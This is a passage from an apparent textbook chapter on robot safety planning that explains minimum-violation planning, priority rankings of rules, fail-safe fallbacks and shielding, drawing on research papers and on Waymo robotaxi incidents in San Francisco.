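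They also compared SALT with two other ways of warning the user. One was an ensemble of five policies that stopped the robot when the policies disagreed. The other, RewardSum, predicted the usual sum of discounted rewards. The table gives errors as percentages of all runs.

| Method | Driving: needless warnings | Driving: missed failures | Arm: needless warnings | Arm: missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
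| Ensemble | 12.31% | 19.80% | 32.65% | 5.26% |
| RewardSum | 4.87% | 35.78% | 8.85% | 22.01% |
| SALT | 1.28% | 4.38% | 13.23% | 12.33% |

SALT was clearly the best in the driving task. In the arm task, the ensemble missed fewer failures, but it stopped the robot in about 60% of runs. If a failure could injure someone, a designer might reasonably prefer the ensemble despite the interruptions.

A safe alternative is useful only if it serves the user's purpose. In case B, the safe place closest to the gate might be the ledge where the robot is already standing. If the user wanted a parcel delivered, another entrance would be a better suggestion even if it were much farther away. Jeong and colleagues therefore compared several measures of similarity with the choices of 20 people, who said which objects they would accept in place of the one requested. A language model and a measure trained on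 simulated preferences both agreed well with these choices. A simpler comparison of text descriptions did badly for the red bowl. When SALT had to replace it, the suggestion was acceptable in only 2.13% of cases if the user wanted to drink soup and 10% if they were sorting the kitchen by colour. When the request was for the red mug to drink soup from, 35% of the people wanted neither of the other objects, so no suggestion could have satisfied them.

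## When every option breaks a rule

In case B, the robot could wait on the ledge while someone reopened the detour or the user chose another goal. In case C, waiting puts it in the river, so it has no safe policy.

Many planners stop at this point. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual problem in the field as finding a strategy that satisfies the specification, and reporting failure if there is none. "No solution" is correct if no safe policy exists, but the robot is still standing on the ledge. If its software has no further instructions, it stays there and drowns, so reporting failure has the same result as waiting, the worst of the three options.

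Minimum-violation planning looks for the path that breaks the rules as little as possible. It needs a way to measure how badly a path breaks each rule and to compare violations of different rules.

### Measuring a violation

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) studies a car that must reach a destination while following rules such as "always travel in the right lane". If something blocks the right lane, the car can reach its destination only by breaking that rule for a while.

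They write each rule as a finite automaton that accepts only the paths that obey the rule. The level of unsafety is the cost of the moments that we would have to delete from the path for the automaton to accept the rest:

λ = min over I of Σ dᵢ ϖ, summed over i in I,

where I is a set of moments whose deletion leaves a path that obeys the rule, dᵢ is the length of moment i, and ϖ is a weight for the rule. For "always travel in the right lane", with a weight of 1, this is simply the number of seconds the car spends outside the right lane.

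Suppose two parked cars block the right lane, and we record once a second whether our car is in the right lane (R) or the left (L). Our car can return to the right lane between the parked cars or stay in the left lane until it has passed both. Reyes Castro and colleagues also use a rule against crossing the dotted centre line, with a fixed penalty of 10 for each crossing.

| Path | Seconds in the left lane | Crossings | Level, lane rule only | Level, both rules |
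|---|---|---|---|---|
| R L L R L L R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| R L L L L L R | 5 | 2 | 5 | 25 |

With the lane rule alone, the planner prefers to weave in and out. With both rules, it stays out.

To find the best path, the planner gives each automaton extra transitions that let it continue after a violation, each with a penalty. It then combines the automata's states with a map of the car's possible movements. The path through this combined map with the lowest total penalty has the lowest level of unsafety.

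A real car has infinitely many possible positions, so the planner builds the map gradually from random samples. It connects each new sample to nearby ones and reroutes earlier paths through it if that improves them. Reyes Castro and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the result converges to the best path as the number of samples grows. At any finite time, the planner's path may still break rules unnecessarily.

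Adding up all the violations would let the car drive on the pavement to avoid enough line crossings. Reyes Castro and his co-authors therefore sort the rules into classes by importance. Staying off the pavement comes first, then not crossing solid lines, then the direction of travel and dotted lines together. The planner compares two paths on the most important class and moves to the next only if they tie, which is called lexicographic ordering. The weights matter only within a class.

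### Simulations and a golf cart

In simulation, the car behaved much as it did in our small example. With rules about the pavement and the direction of travel, it returned to its lane between two obstacles, on a path with a level of unsafety of 46.4. Adding a penalty for crossing dotted lines raised that path's level to 87.4, so the planner switched to a path that stayed out of the lane, with a level of 84.1.

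Another simulation shows that ranking rules above travel time can lead to a longer route. After 60 seconds of computing, the planner had found a path with a level of (0, 0, 28.3) for the three classes. After 120 seconds it had one with a level of (0, 0, 1.6), which broke the direction rule only slightly as the car turned into its lane. But this path had a travel cost of 215.8, compared with 122.3 for the path that weaved between the obstacles, which a passenger might well have preferred.

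Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the planner on a golf cart on the campus of the National University of Singapore. The cart had two laser range finders to detect obstacles and used prepared maps of the lanes and pavements. It planned while driving at about 10 kilometres per hour. In the trial they describe, it moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car and then returned to its own lane, even though the road's curve made it quicker to cut through the oncoming lane. They give no success rates, so the trial shows that the method can run on a real vehicle but not how reliable it is.

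### Relaxing driving rules in order of priority

The golf-cart planner considers all the rules at once and penalizes violations. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) instead starts by requiring every rule to hold and relaxes rules only when it can't satisfy them all. Suppose there are three classes of rules, with class 1 the least important. The algorithm first tries to control the car without relaxing any rules. If that fails, it relaxes class 1, then class 2 alone, then classes 1 and 2, then class 3 alone, and so on, stopping at the first combination that works. With N classes there are 2ᴺ combinations, so the number of classes has to stay small.

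For each combination, the algorithm solves a small optimization problem at each time step, usually in less than 0.01 seconds. A failure doesn't prove that the rules conflict, because the controller chooses its actions step by step and an earlier choice may have left it with no way to obey them all.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method in three simulated scenarios with eight rules, including keeping clear of pedestrians and other vehicles, staying in lane and driving above a minimum speed. Each rule has a violation score between 0 and 1. The car could not keep all the rules in any scenario, but relaxing the least important one, the minimum speed, was enough each time.

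In the second scenario, the car slowed down, which gave it a violation score of 0.646 for the speed rule. Leaving its lane would have scored 0.124 for the lane rule and 0.111 for the speed rule. Many drivers would leave the lane, but the algorithm slows the car down because the lane rule ranks higher.

In the third scenario, the car stopped behind a parked vehicle, obeying every rule except the minimum speed. This was the best solution under the priorities, but Xiao and his co-authors wrote that it might not be desirable, and they relaxed the lane and comfort rules as well. The car then passed the vehicle, with scores of 0.058 for the lane rule and 0.359 for speed. They overrode their own ranking, which shows how hard it is to write one that gives sensible results in every situation. The ranking had no separate rule about making progress, so only the minimum-speed rule, the weakest one, favored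 moving forward.

The same method can check whether a violation was necessary. Given a path from another source, the algorithm looks for a better one and rejects the original if it finds one. In the first scenario, it rejected a hand-drawn path with a speed score of 0.682 because 0.539 was possible. This test is useful for checking a claim that a robot had no choice, but it is very strict because it rejects any path even slightly worse than the best alternative. Xiao and colleagues suggest adding a "provisional pass" for such cases.

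### Turning a ranking into a single number

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, return to a full lexicographic comparison. Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance from a lane boundary. It gives each path a robustness η for each rule, which is positive if the path obeys the rule with room to spare and negative if the path breaks it. The cost is

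c = −min(0, η),

so a path that obeys a rule by a wide margin gets no credit to offset a violation elsewhere.

Comparing these costs lexicographically makes the planner too sensitive to tiny differences. Given options with costs (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), it would choose the first option, accepting a much larger violation of the second rule to reduce the first cost by 0.001. Halder and colleagues therefore round each cost to one of a few levels, with level 0 reserved for no violation.

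Rounding also lets them combine the costs into a single number. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The highest levels are 1, 6 and 3, and the combined cost is

s = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: overtakes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
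| a: overtakes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| c: gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| e: stays in lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| d: collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The worst result on progress and lane together adds 4 × 6 + 3 = 27 to s, which is less than the 32 that a collision adds. No combination of lesser violations can outweigh a collision, so a standard optimizer can enforce the ranking by minimizing s. This works only because each cost has a maximum. If the lane cost could grow without limit, a large enough lane violation would outweigh a collision.

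To minimize s, the planner tries many random sequences of steering and acceleration, gives more weight to the better ones and samples again around the result. It repeats this 20 times, starting with 1,000 samples and ending with 100. With finitely many samples, it isn't guaranteed to find the best path.

Halder and his co-authors tested the planner with 12 rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with the usual method for lexicographic problems, which minimizes the most important cost, fixes the result and then minimizes the next one. The usual method failed to find a feasible path in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, the two methods produced paths of nearly identical quality, but the new planner took 0.38 seconds on average and the usual method took 4.9. Each time step in the simulation lasts 0.2 seconds, so the new planner would be too slow to replan at every step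 on the workstation they used. They have not yet tested it on a real vehicle.

### Priorities against weights on the collapsing ledge

The robot in case C faces a harder comparison than these cars, because crossing the bridge carries a small chance of a large harm, while going through the flowers is certain to cause a small one. The driving planners assume that each action has one outcome, but their methods for comparing violations also work with probabilities. Let R be the harm of falling into the river and F the harm of crushing the flowers. This comparison ignores the benefit of reaching the gate.

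| Option | Chance of falling in the river | Chance of crushing the flowers | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100% | 0 | R |
| Bridge | 9.75% | 0 | 0.0975R |
| Flower bed | 0 | 100% | F |

The robot never waits, whether it gives strict priority to avoiding the river or weighs the harms. With strict priority, it walks through the flower bed, because that is the only option with no chance of a fall. If it weighs the harms, it takes the bridge when 0.0975R is less than F, or when the river counts for less than about 10.26 times as much as the flower bed. For example, it takes the bridge at a ratio of 5 and walks through the flower bed at a ratio of 20.

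As in case B, strict priority needs no numerical weights or risk estimate. With weights, a designer who thinks the ratio is between 5 and 20 has no clear answer, and the choice also depends on the estimated risk. If each action on the bridge had a 1% chance of a fall instead of 5%, the robot would switch at a ratio of about 50. Halder and colleagues add that weights depend heavily on the scenario and that people easily misread them.

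But under strict priority, the robot ignores how much of the lesser harm it does. It would crush nine flower beds, or nine hundred, to avoid the bridge. With R = 100F, a robot that weighs the harms would crush nine beds but not ten, because the bridge's expected harm is 9.75F. And, as in case B, even a negligible risk of a fall outweighs everything ranked below it. Rounding doesn't help here, because Halder and his co-authors reserve level 0 for no violation at all, so even the smallest chance of a fall would count as level 1. It would help only if crossing the flower bed also carried a tiny risk of a fall, since both risks could then round to the same level.

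In case C as described, the flower bed seems the better choice. Most people would accept some crushed flowers to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing a robot, and both methods lead to this choice if the robot is worth more than about ten flower beds. Strict priority is a reasonable shortcut when the harms differ this much in size and the more serious one is fairly likely. When the serious harm is very unlikely, or the lesser one can occur many times, the designer has to estimate the weights.

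### Whether the goal should give way

The main objection to the 2013 method of Reyes Castro and colleagues is that it considers only paths that reach the goal, and minimizes the level of unsafety among those. This restriction doesn't matter in case C, because waiting is the worst option anyway. But suppose the robot is in case B and its designer has marked the bridge as impassable. The only path to the gate then goes through the flower bed, so the planner takes it, even though the robot could have waited on the ledge without harming anything.

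Counting the ledge as an acceptable place to finish would be a poor fix, because the robot would then never leave it, even in case A. Staying there breaks no rules and takes no time. A better solution is to put the goal into the ranking. If the robot's priorities, in order, are to avoid the river, spare the flowers, reach the gate and save time, it takes the detour in case A, waits in case B and walks through the flower bed in case C.

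Halder and colleagues treat progress as a rule, so the designer can rank it against the others. In their overtaking example it ranks above staying in lane, and the car goes round the broken-down vehicle. If we swap the two, the planner chooses path e and the car stays where it is. Tůmová and colleagues also let the planner give up the goal, but they use weights instead of a ranking. The robot earns a reward for each task or rule it satisfies, and the planner maximizes the total. If reaching the gate is worth 5 and sparing the flowers is worth 3, the robot in case B crushes the flowers. The robot gets all of a rule's reward or none of it, so once it has stepped on one flower, it gains nothing by sparing the others.

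A designer can also mark some rules as never to be relaxed. The golf cart's planner does this for obstacles by discarding any movement that hits one. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. In its example, a vehicle has to visit five regions, but obstacles completely surround some of them. The path planner allows only collision-free moves, so it gives up the unreachable regions and finds a route that violates the task as little as possible. The vehicle then learns to follow that route from one waypoint to the next.

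Such rules are safe only if the robot always has some way to obey them. If the designer forbids both the river and the flower bed absolutely, the robot waits in case B, as it should. In case C, the robot has no certain way to obey, so the planner again reports failure and the robot drowns. The definition of failure also needs care when outcomes are uncertain. Cai and colleagues call a task feasible if some policy has a nonzero chance of completing it, so reaching the gate without harm is feasible even in case C, because the bridge usually holds. A learner that minimizes violations only when the task is infeasible would therefore never compare the bridge with the flower bed.

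Halder and colleagues' minimum-violation planner runs only after an ordinary planner has failed to satisfy every rule and a repair program, if the system has one, has failed to fix the plan. Because the resulting path breaks rules by design, they suggest that a safety operator or an automated verification system should approve it before the car follows it. Without approval, the car carries out an emergency manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

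In case B this works well, since the robot can wait for an answer and an operator who knows about the flowers can refuse. In case C the ledge may collapse before the operator replies, and the robot has no harmless manoeuvre to fall back on. The operator would have to approve a rule in advance, such as "cross the flower bed if the ledge starts to give way".

### Duties that apply once a duty is broken

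That instruction is an example of a contrary-to-duty obligation, which tells an agent what it ought to do given that it will break another obligation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a well-known puzzle about such obligations in 1963. In slightly simplified form, it has four statements:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
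- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He doesn't go.

All four can plainly be true together, and none follows from the others. But in standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, while the last two imply that he ought not to, and the logic doesn't allow contradictory obligations. We can rewrite the conditionals to remove the contradiction, but then one of the statements follows from another. For example, if we read the third as "it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them", it follows from the first. So does "it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he burns their house down".

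One way out is to rank the possible outcomes instead of listing what ought to be true. We can rank them by the penalties a minimum-violation planner assigns to broken rules. Here, the more important rule is that Jones goes, and the less important rule is that he tells them he is coming if and only if he goes, so that his message is accurate.

| What Jones does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Goes and tells them | (0, 0) |
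| Goes without telling them | (0, 1) |
| Stays at home and says nothing | (1, 0) |
| Stays at home but says he is coming | (1, 1) |

While all four outcomes are open, the best is for Jones to go and tell them. If we assume he stays at home, only the last two remain, and the better one is to say nothing. The two pieces of advice don't conflict, because each picks the best of a different set of options. A planner that recorded only whether Jones had broken a rule would rate the last two outcomes the same.

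However, Jones could still go, and a planner that controlled all his actions would send him. Advice about what to do if he stays is useful for a planner that doesn't control that choice, such as software that takes over a car after the driver has left the lane.

Experiments by Halder and his colleagues show what happens when a planner lacks instructions of this kind. A car that has left its lane to overtake should come back promptly. The standard measure of robustness records only the largest deviation from the lane, so once a car is outside, a path that returns and one that stays outside can get the same score. In one test of 21 possible paths for such a car, the 11 that turned back towards the lane all scored the same. A measure based only on how long a violation lasts did worse in a simulated intersection, where the car drove off the road and never came back.

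Their own measure combines the size of a violation with how long it will last. With this measure, the car in the same intersection moved aside to let an ambulance pass and quickly returned to its lane. The level of unsafety has a similar effect because it rises with every extra second in the wrong lane. Neither method needs a separate rule requiring the car to return to its lane.

Other duties do need a separate rule. If the robot crushes the flowers, it ought to tell the gardener, but telling the gardener doesn't reduce the damage. The designer can write this rule as an automaton that tracks whether the robot has entered the flower bed and whether it has since made a report. A robot that never enters the bed satisfies the rule automatically. In case C, if this rule ranks below the other two, the robot walks through the flower bed and then reports the damage. The designer should penalize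 a missing report rather than reward each report, because a large enough reward for reporting damage would give the robot a reason to cause it.

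## Stopping, retreating and asking for help

When the robot in case C starts planning, it can already only choose between harms. Most agents get into trouble more gradually. A car drives towards a crest it can't see over, or a delivery robot enters a corridor that someone then blocks. Such an agent can often avoid harm altogether if it has a good fallback. A fallback is what the agent does when it has no acceptable way to continue towards the goal, such as stopping, going back the way it came, or asking a person for help.

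### What a fallback needs

A fallback is safe if it meets three conditions:

- The agent can start it from any state that its next move may lead to.
- It ends in a state where the agent can stay for as long as necessary, and it enters no forbidden state on the way.
- The agent has checked all this before it makes the move.

Doing nothing works for the robot in case B, because it can wait on the ledge for ever, but it doesn't work for a moving car. Suppose the car from earlier sections is 60 metres from the wall at 30 metres per second. If its software does nothing, the car keeps its speed and hits the wall after two seconds. If it brakes fully at once, it stops with 3.75 metres to spare. The car covers that distance in an eighth of a second at its initial speed, so if it delays braking any longer than that, it hits the wall.

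In case C, doing nothing fails for a different reason. The robot can wait, but the ledge collapses under it. The middle of the bridge has no safe fallback either, since every action there risks a fall. To guarantee a way out, the robot has to account for this before it steps onto the bridge.

### Fail-safe planning

An agent that follows these conditions can plan in a simple loop:

1. Start with a fallback that is already verified.
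2. Propose a move, and look for a fallback that would work from every state the move could lead to.
3. If there is one, make the move and keep the new fallback. If not, carry out the old one.

We can prove by induction that this agent never enters a forbidden state. It starts with a verified fallback, and it makes a new move only if it has verified a fallback to follow afterwards. When it can't find one, it follows the fallback it already has, which leads safely to a state where it can stay. The search may miss a fallback that exists, but then the agent only loses some progress.

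In case B, the robot's initial fallback is to wait. It considers stepping onto the bridge, finds no fallback from the middle, and stays on the ledge. In case C, the induction can't begin because the robot has no safe fallback at the start.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) applies this argument to a car whose view is partly blocked. The paper cites three collisions in 2023 and 2024 involving cars run by Waymo, a driverless taxi company. In one, a delivery truck had hidden a cyclist from the car.

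Their planner builds a tree of possible speeds for the next five seconds and keeps a branch only if it passes two tests. The "hope" test requires that the car hits nothing if visible traffic moves as predicted and nothing emerges from hidden areas. The "prepare" test requires that the car could then brake to a halt without hitting anything, wherever hidden vehicles might be by that time. The planner chooses the branch with the lowest cost in the hoped-for case. If no branch passes, the car brakes, which the previous planning cycle showed to be safe.

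The guarantee assumes that the car starts with a safe fallback and that it accounts for every position other vehicles could occupy. In practice, its calculation of those positions relies on other road users following the traffic rules. Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight.

The simulated test has a single lane with a crest ahead, where the distance the car can see shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car starts at 14 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and begins braking one planning cycle (0.2 seconds) after deciding to. At its starting speed it needs 22.4 metres to stop, which is more than it can see near the crest. To stop within 15 metres, it has to slow to about 11.3 metres per second.

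Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of the planner. The version that ignored hidden vehicles kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time when a stationary car appeared. The second version added a safety filter that checked the plan against possible hidden vehicles. It drove normally for two seconds and then made an emergency stop whether or not anything was there. If the road was clear, it then accelerated hard until the filter intervened again. The full planner slowed down in advance, so the filter never intervened, and it could still stop for the hidden car.

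The last two versions both avoided the collision, but the full planner didn't need its fallback when the road was clear. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one scenario run with and without the hidden car. The simulation also puts all other traffic ahead of the car, so it can't show how a sudden stop would affect anyone behind.

### Finding a way out in limited time

Braking is an easy fallback to check because it is always known in advance. In other problems the agent has to search for a way out and may have very little time before its next action is due.

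Real-time search methods look ahead as far as time allows, move towards the most promising state they have found, and repeat. Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, showed that a standard method of this kind, LSS-LRTA\*, often runs into dead ends. Their remedy starts with a test, supplied by the designer, that recognizes refuges. In a game with moving obstacles, a refuge is a bunker that the obstacles can't enter. For a vehicle, it is any state with zero speed. (Cserna and colleagues call these states "safe", but in our terms a moving car with enough room to brake is in a safe state too.)

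The simplest approach is to run the standard method and note any refuges it happens to find. This helped, but it didn't reliably keep the agent safe. Another approach is to examine every state within ten steps before doing anything else. This works if there is always a refuge within ten steps, but it makes the agent slow. A vehicle that can change its speed by only one unit per step will never go faster than 9, because at higher speeds it couldn't confirm within ten steps that it can stop.

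Their main algorithm, SafeRTS, looks for refuges only where it would like to go:

1. Search towards the goal, examining ten states.
2. Take the most promising state found so far and examine up to ten more states, looking for a route from there to a refuge.
3. If there is a route, remember it and set the allowance back to ten. If not, double the allowance. Return to the search for the goal.
4. When time runs out, head for the most promising state, but only as far as the last point with a known route to a refuge. If there is no such point, stay put if possible.

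Cserna and colleagues tested SafeRTS on 100 versions of the obstacle game and on 75 runs around three racetracks. LSS-LRTA\* still crashed in some runs when it could examine 1,000 states per action, while SafeRTS never failed.

They also proved that SafeRTS keeps the agent safe and eventually reaches the goal under certain conditions, including that the agent starts in a refuge, can wait in any refuge, and can reach the goal from every refuge. The proof covers a version that commits only to moves that end in a refuge. That version did slightly worse in the tests than the one described above. Some runs of the obstacle game also break the conditions by starting outside a refuge, so the perfect record there is encouraging but not guaranteed by the theorem.

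No method can guarantee safety in every problem. Suppose the agent reaches a fork where it can't turn back, and one branch leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. If it has time to examine only k states and the branches look identical for more than k states, it has to guess. Whichever branch a method picks, we can construct a problem with the goal on the other one. An agent can avoid this risk only if someone has arranged the world so that refuges are close together.

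### When outside events can do damage

SafeRTS needs only one route to a refuge because it assumes the agent can predict exactly what will happen along it. If the agent can't predict whether a ship will cross the route, one route isn't enough.

In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) consider agents in a world where outside events may occur after each action. They call a state safe if no sequence of events can turn it into a dead end while the agent does nothing. This is a useful test of whether a state is a good place to wait. The ledge is safe in this sense in case B but not in case C, where the collapse is an outside event.

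To make progress, the agent usually has to leave these waiting places. It travels between them on robust plans, which work whatever events occur. For each step of a plan, the planner identifies the facts that events might have changed by then, and it rejects the plan if the action at that step depends on any of them. This test is cautious and can reject plans that would have worked.

In one example, an underwater vehicle collects samples in an area where a ship may pass. The vehicle can reach one crossing in five steps, while the ship needs eight, so the vehicle goes ahead. At another crossing, the ship could arrive in time to hit the vehicle, so the vehicle stops beforehand, checks where the ship is, and plans a new route that passes behind the ship.

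Robust plans tend to be short, because more can go wrong the longer the agent is exposed. The planner therefore limits the number of unsafe actions in a row, starting at one and raising the limit until it finds a plan.

Chrpa and colleagues tested the method on six problems with the underwater vehicle and six based on a video game in which the agent crosses platforms that shrink and disappear. The table shows how many of 100 runs succeeded on each problem.

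| Method | Underwater vehicle | Shrinking platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action becomes impossible | 49 to 98 | 1 to 24 |
| Replan after every event | 47 to 93 | 0 to 15 |
| Retreat when danger is close | 80 to 100 | 83 to 100 |
| Robust plans between safe states | 100 | 100 |

Replanning does badly because it often starts after the agent is stuck or destroyed. Retreating from danger works much better, but on the platform problems it took more than twice as many actions as robust planning. A planner that tried to prepare a complete policy for all possible events solved only one of the twelve problems within half an hour.

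The method can be too cautious in harder problems. A large platform can vanish in three steps, so no robust plan crosses three of them in a row, and the agent of Chrpa and colleagues would wait on solid ground for ever. A more flexible agent could step onto the first platform, watch the other two, and go back if they shrank. The method also relies on the designer to describe which states are safe, just as SafeRTS relies on a test for refuges.

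### A ladder of fallbacks

An agent that has stopped safely still has a task to finish. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, give a robot four fallbacks to try in order. Normally the robot generates several candidate movements, a learned model ranks them by expected progress and risk, and a shield with fixed rules removes the ones it considers unsafe. If none is left, the robot goes through the following steps:

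1. **Stop**, with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for that type of robot.
2. **Recover**, by reversing to the last state in which the shield allowed some movement.
3. **Replan**, with more candidates, more variety and a shorter horizon.
4. **Escalate**, by asking a person to take control remotely.

Stopping comes first because it needs no new plan and gives the robot time to try the other steps. To keep stopping possible, the shield rejects any movement that would leave the robot unable to carry out the verified stop. This is the fail-safe induction again. Zhong and colleagues write that the robot tries the steps in order until one succeeds. Since the stop should always succeed, "success" must mean that the robot can continue its task. Otherwise it would never try the second step.

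They tested several versions of the system on simulated household tasks, with 600 runs of each.

| Version | Task success | Collisions | Stuck | Human intervention | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| With the shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| With the learned ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
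| With the shield, random choice of movement | 31% | 7% | 22% | 29% | 12% |

The full system had a significantly higher success rate than the shield alone, but its three-point lead over the ranking alone could be due to chance. The remaining 3% of collisions suggest that the shield's model of the robot or its surroundings was sometimes wrong. All the authors work for a company that makes robot control systems. They have not tested the full system on a real robot.

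Zhong and colleagues list the frequency of each fallback among their measures but publish only the total. The 8% for the full system could be mostly brief stops or mostly calls for help, which would have very different consequences. People intervened in 12% of runs, so at least some interventions must have happened without the ladder.

### Choosing a new destination

A robot on the ground can reasonably start by stopping where it is. A drone can hover for a while, but it eventually has to land, and the nearest flat surface may be on fire or full of people. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025) presents FORTRESS, which finds a suitable landing place from a general description such as "empty flat roofs".

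FORTRESS does the slow work while the robot is operating normally. A model that handles images and text marks possible landing places in the camera image, which took 5.8 seconds on average on the drone. Another model lists possible dangers, such as high temperature or people nearby. This took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model used. FORTRESS stores the results until a separate monitor raises an alarm.

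To recognize a danger quickly, FORTRESS turns a description of the objects around a place into numbers that represent its meaning. It does the same for each listed danger and measures how close the two sets of numbers are. It treats the place as unsafe if its description is unusually close to a danger compared with descriptions of situations the robot has handled safely. In a room under construction, the system accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person on a ladder as an injury risk.

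After an alarm, the system solves a reach-avoid problem, with the landing place as the goal and the dangerous areas as forbidden states. If it finds no safe path, it tries another landing place or another kind of fallback. Checking a description took about 0.01 seconds and planning the path took 1.3 seconds.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and carried out a safe landing on a roof in more than 90% of cases. Ganai and colleagues compared it with two adapted versions of earlier methods. One did not take into account what the objects it detected were, and planned paths close to a rooftop party. The other kept away from every object it detected, so it often found no path. FORTRESS failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. In a demonstration with a real drone, it chose a roof garden over a burning building, a construction site and a rooftop car park.

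Danger detection is less reliable than the landing results might suggest. On data from the construction room, the best version caught 82% of unsafe descriptions and correctly accepted 98% of safe ones. The tests also begin after the alarm, so they don't measure how often a drone would need a fallback in normal use.

FORTRESS doesn't meet the third condition for a safe fallback, because it looks for a complete path only after something has gone wrong. Ganai and colleagues prove that the robot can safely follow a path the planner has found with enough margin, but they don't prove that such a path will exist. Planning also takes 1.3 seconds, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels about 13 metres. It would be sensible to keep a verified stop ready at all times, as in the ladder, and use FORTRESS to decide where to go next.

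### Why the frequency of stopping matters

A robot that never moves has no collisions, so a low collision rate isn't enough to show that a system works well. Suppose a robot collides in 10% of its runs, and a new version gives up at the start of every second run. Its collision rate falls to 5%, but it is no safer when it tries the task.

Zhong and colleagues' results show a milder form of this. Adding the shield to the original policy cut collisions from 18% to 4%, but the robot got stuck more often and completed almost no extra tasks. Judged by collisions alone, the version that chose its movements at random was better than the one that used only the learned ranking, yet it succeeded half as often.

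For these reasons, Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a system falls back as well as how often it collides. Frequent stops also affect people other than the user, because a stopped robot takes up space and a robot that asks for help takes up someone's time. These burdens are small when one robot stops, but they can grow quickly when hundreds stop for the same reason.

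### The San Francisco power cut

This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025. Nearly 130,000 residents lost electricity, and traffic signals went dark across about a third of the city, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Driverless cars stopped in intersections and blocked major streets.

Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo later said the power cut caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

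How long cars wait for help depends heavily on when their requests arrive. Suppose 20 people each answer two requests a minute. If 600 requests arrive evenly over an hour, that is ten a minute, and the staff can easily keep up. If all 600 arrive at once, the last car waits 15 minutes. A company that staffs for the average rate of requests will have far too few people during a power cut, when almost every car meets the same problem.

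Waymo said it was updating its cars to recognize power cuts better and follow emergency traffic rules. It also said it would expand its training for firefighters and police on dealing with the cars.

Similar problems returned on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks. City officials and transport campaigners said several driverless cars had stalled in traffic lanes, and some had reportedly run out of battery power. Shuttle buses and tow trucks got stuck in the same congestion, and removing some of the cars took three to four hours.

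Later that month, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary to ask for stricter rules. These would require companies to keep disabled vehicles from obstructing traffic lanes, adapt their routes and services during emergencies, share live data with the city, and show in tests that their cars could cope with large public events. Lurie warned that in a major emergency, the stalled vehicles could have blocked fire engines and ambulances.

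Stopping may have looked like a safe fallback for each car on its own, because it was available and kept the car from hitting anything. But the three conditions, as we stated them, cover only the agent's own forbidden states. If "blocking an ambulance" isn't among them, a planner can prove that stopping in the middle of an intersection is safe. The designer could require the car to clear the intersection and pull over before it stops. The car would have to be able to do this even when many others are looking for a space at the same time, and a planner that considers one car at a time can't guarantee that.

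A stop can also become less safe the longer it lasts. A car with a flat battery can't move out of the way, even if someone answers its request for help. Stalled cars can also delay the tow trucks that they and others need. A company can reduce these risks by training its cars to handle more situations without help, keeping extra staff available, and sending fewer cars into an area where many have already stopped.

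However, fewer stops are not always better. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents. In one, a car tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which police vehicles weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. On 20 November it recalled its cars over their behaviour around closed freeway lanes and at intersections where a person directs the traffic. The recall was a software update, so the cars stayed in service on other roads.

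Hogan doesn't connect the recall with the power cut, but notes that police may direct traffic by hand during an outage. A car that stops at a dark signal to wait for confirmation may block the intersection. If it instead treats the signal as a four-way stop, it may drive through when an officer is telling it to wait.

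## Shielding: blocking unsafe actions as they are proposed

A fallback helps only if the agent switches to it in time. In many systems, a shield triggers the switch. This component checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. The agent can then be an unverified neural network, because its actions take effect only if they pass the shield.

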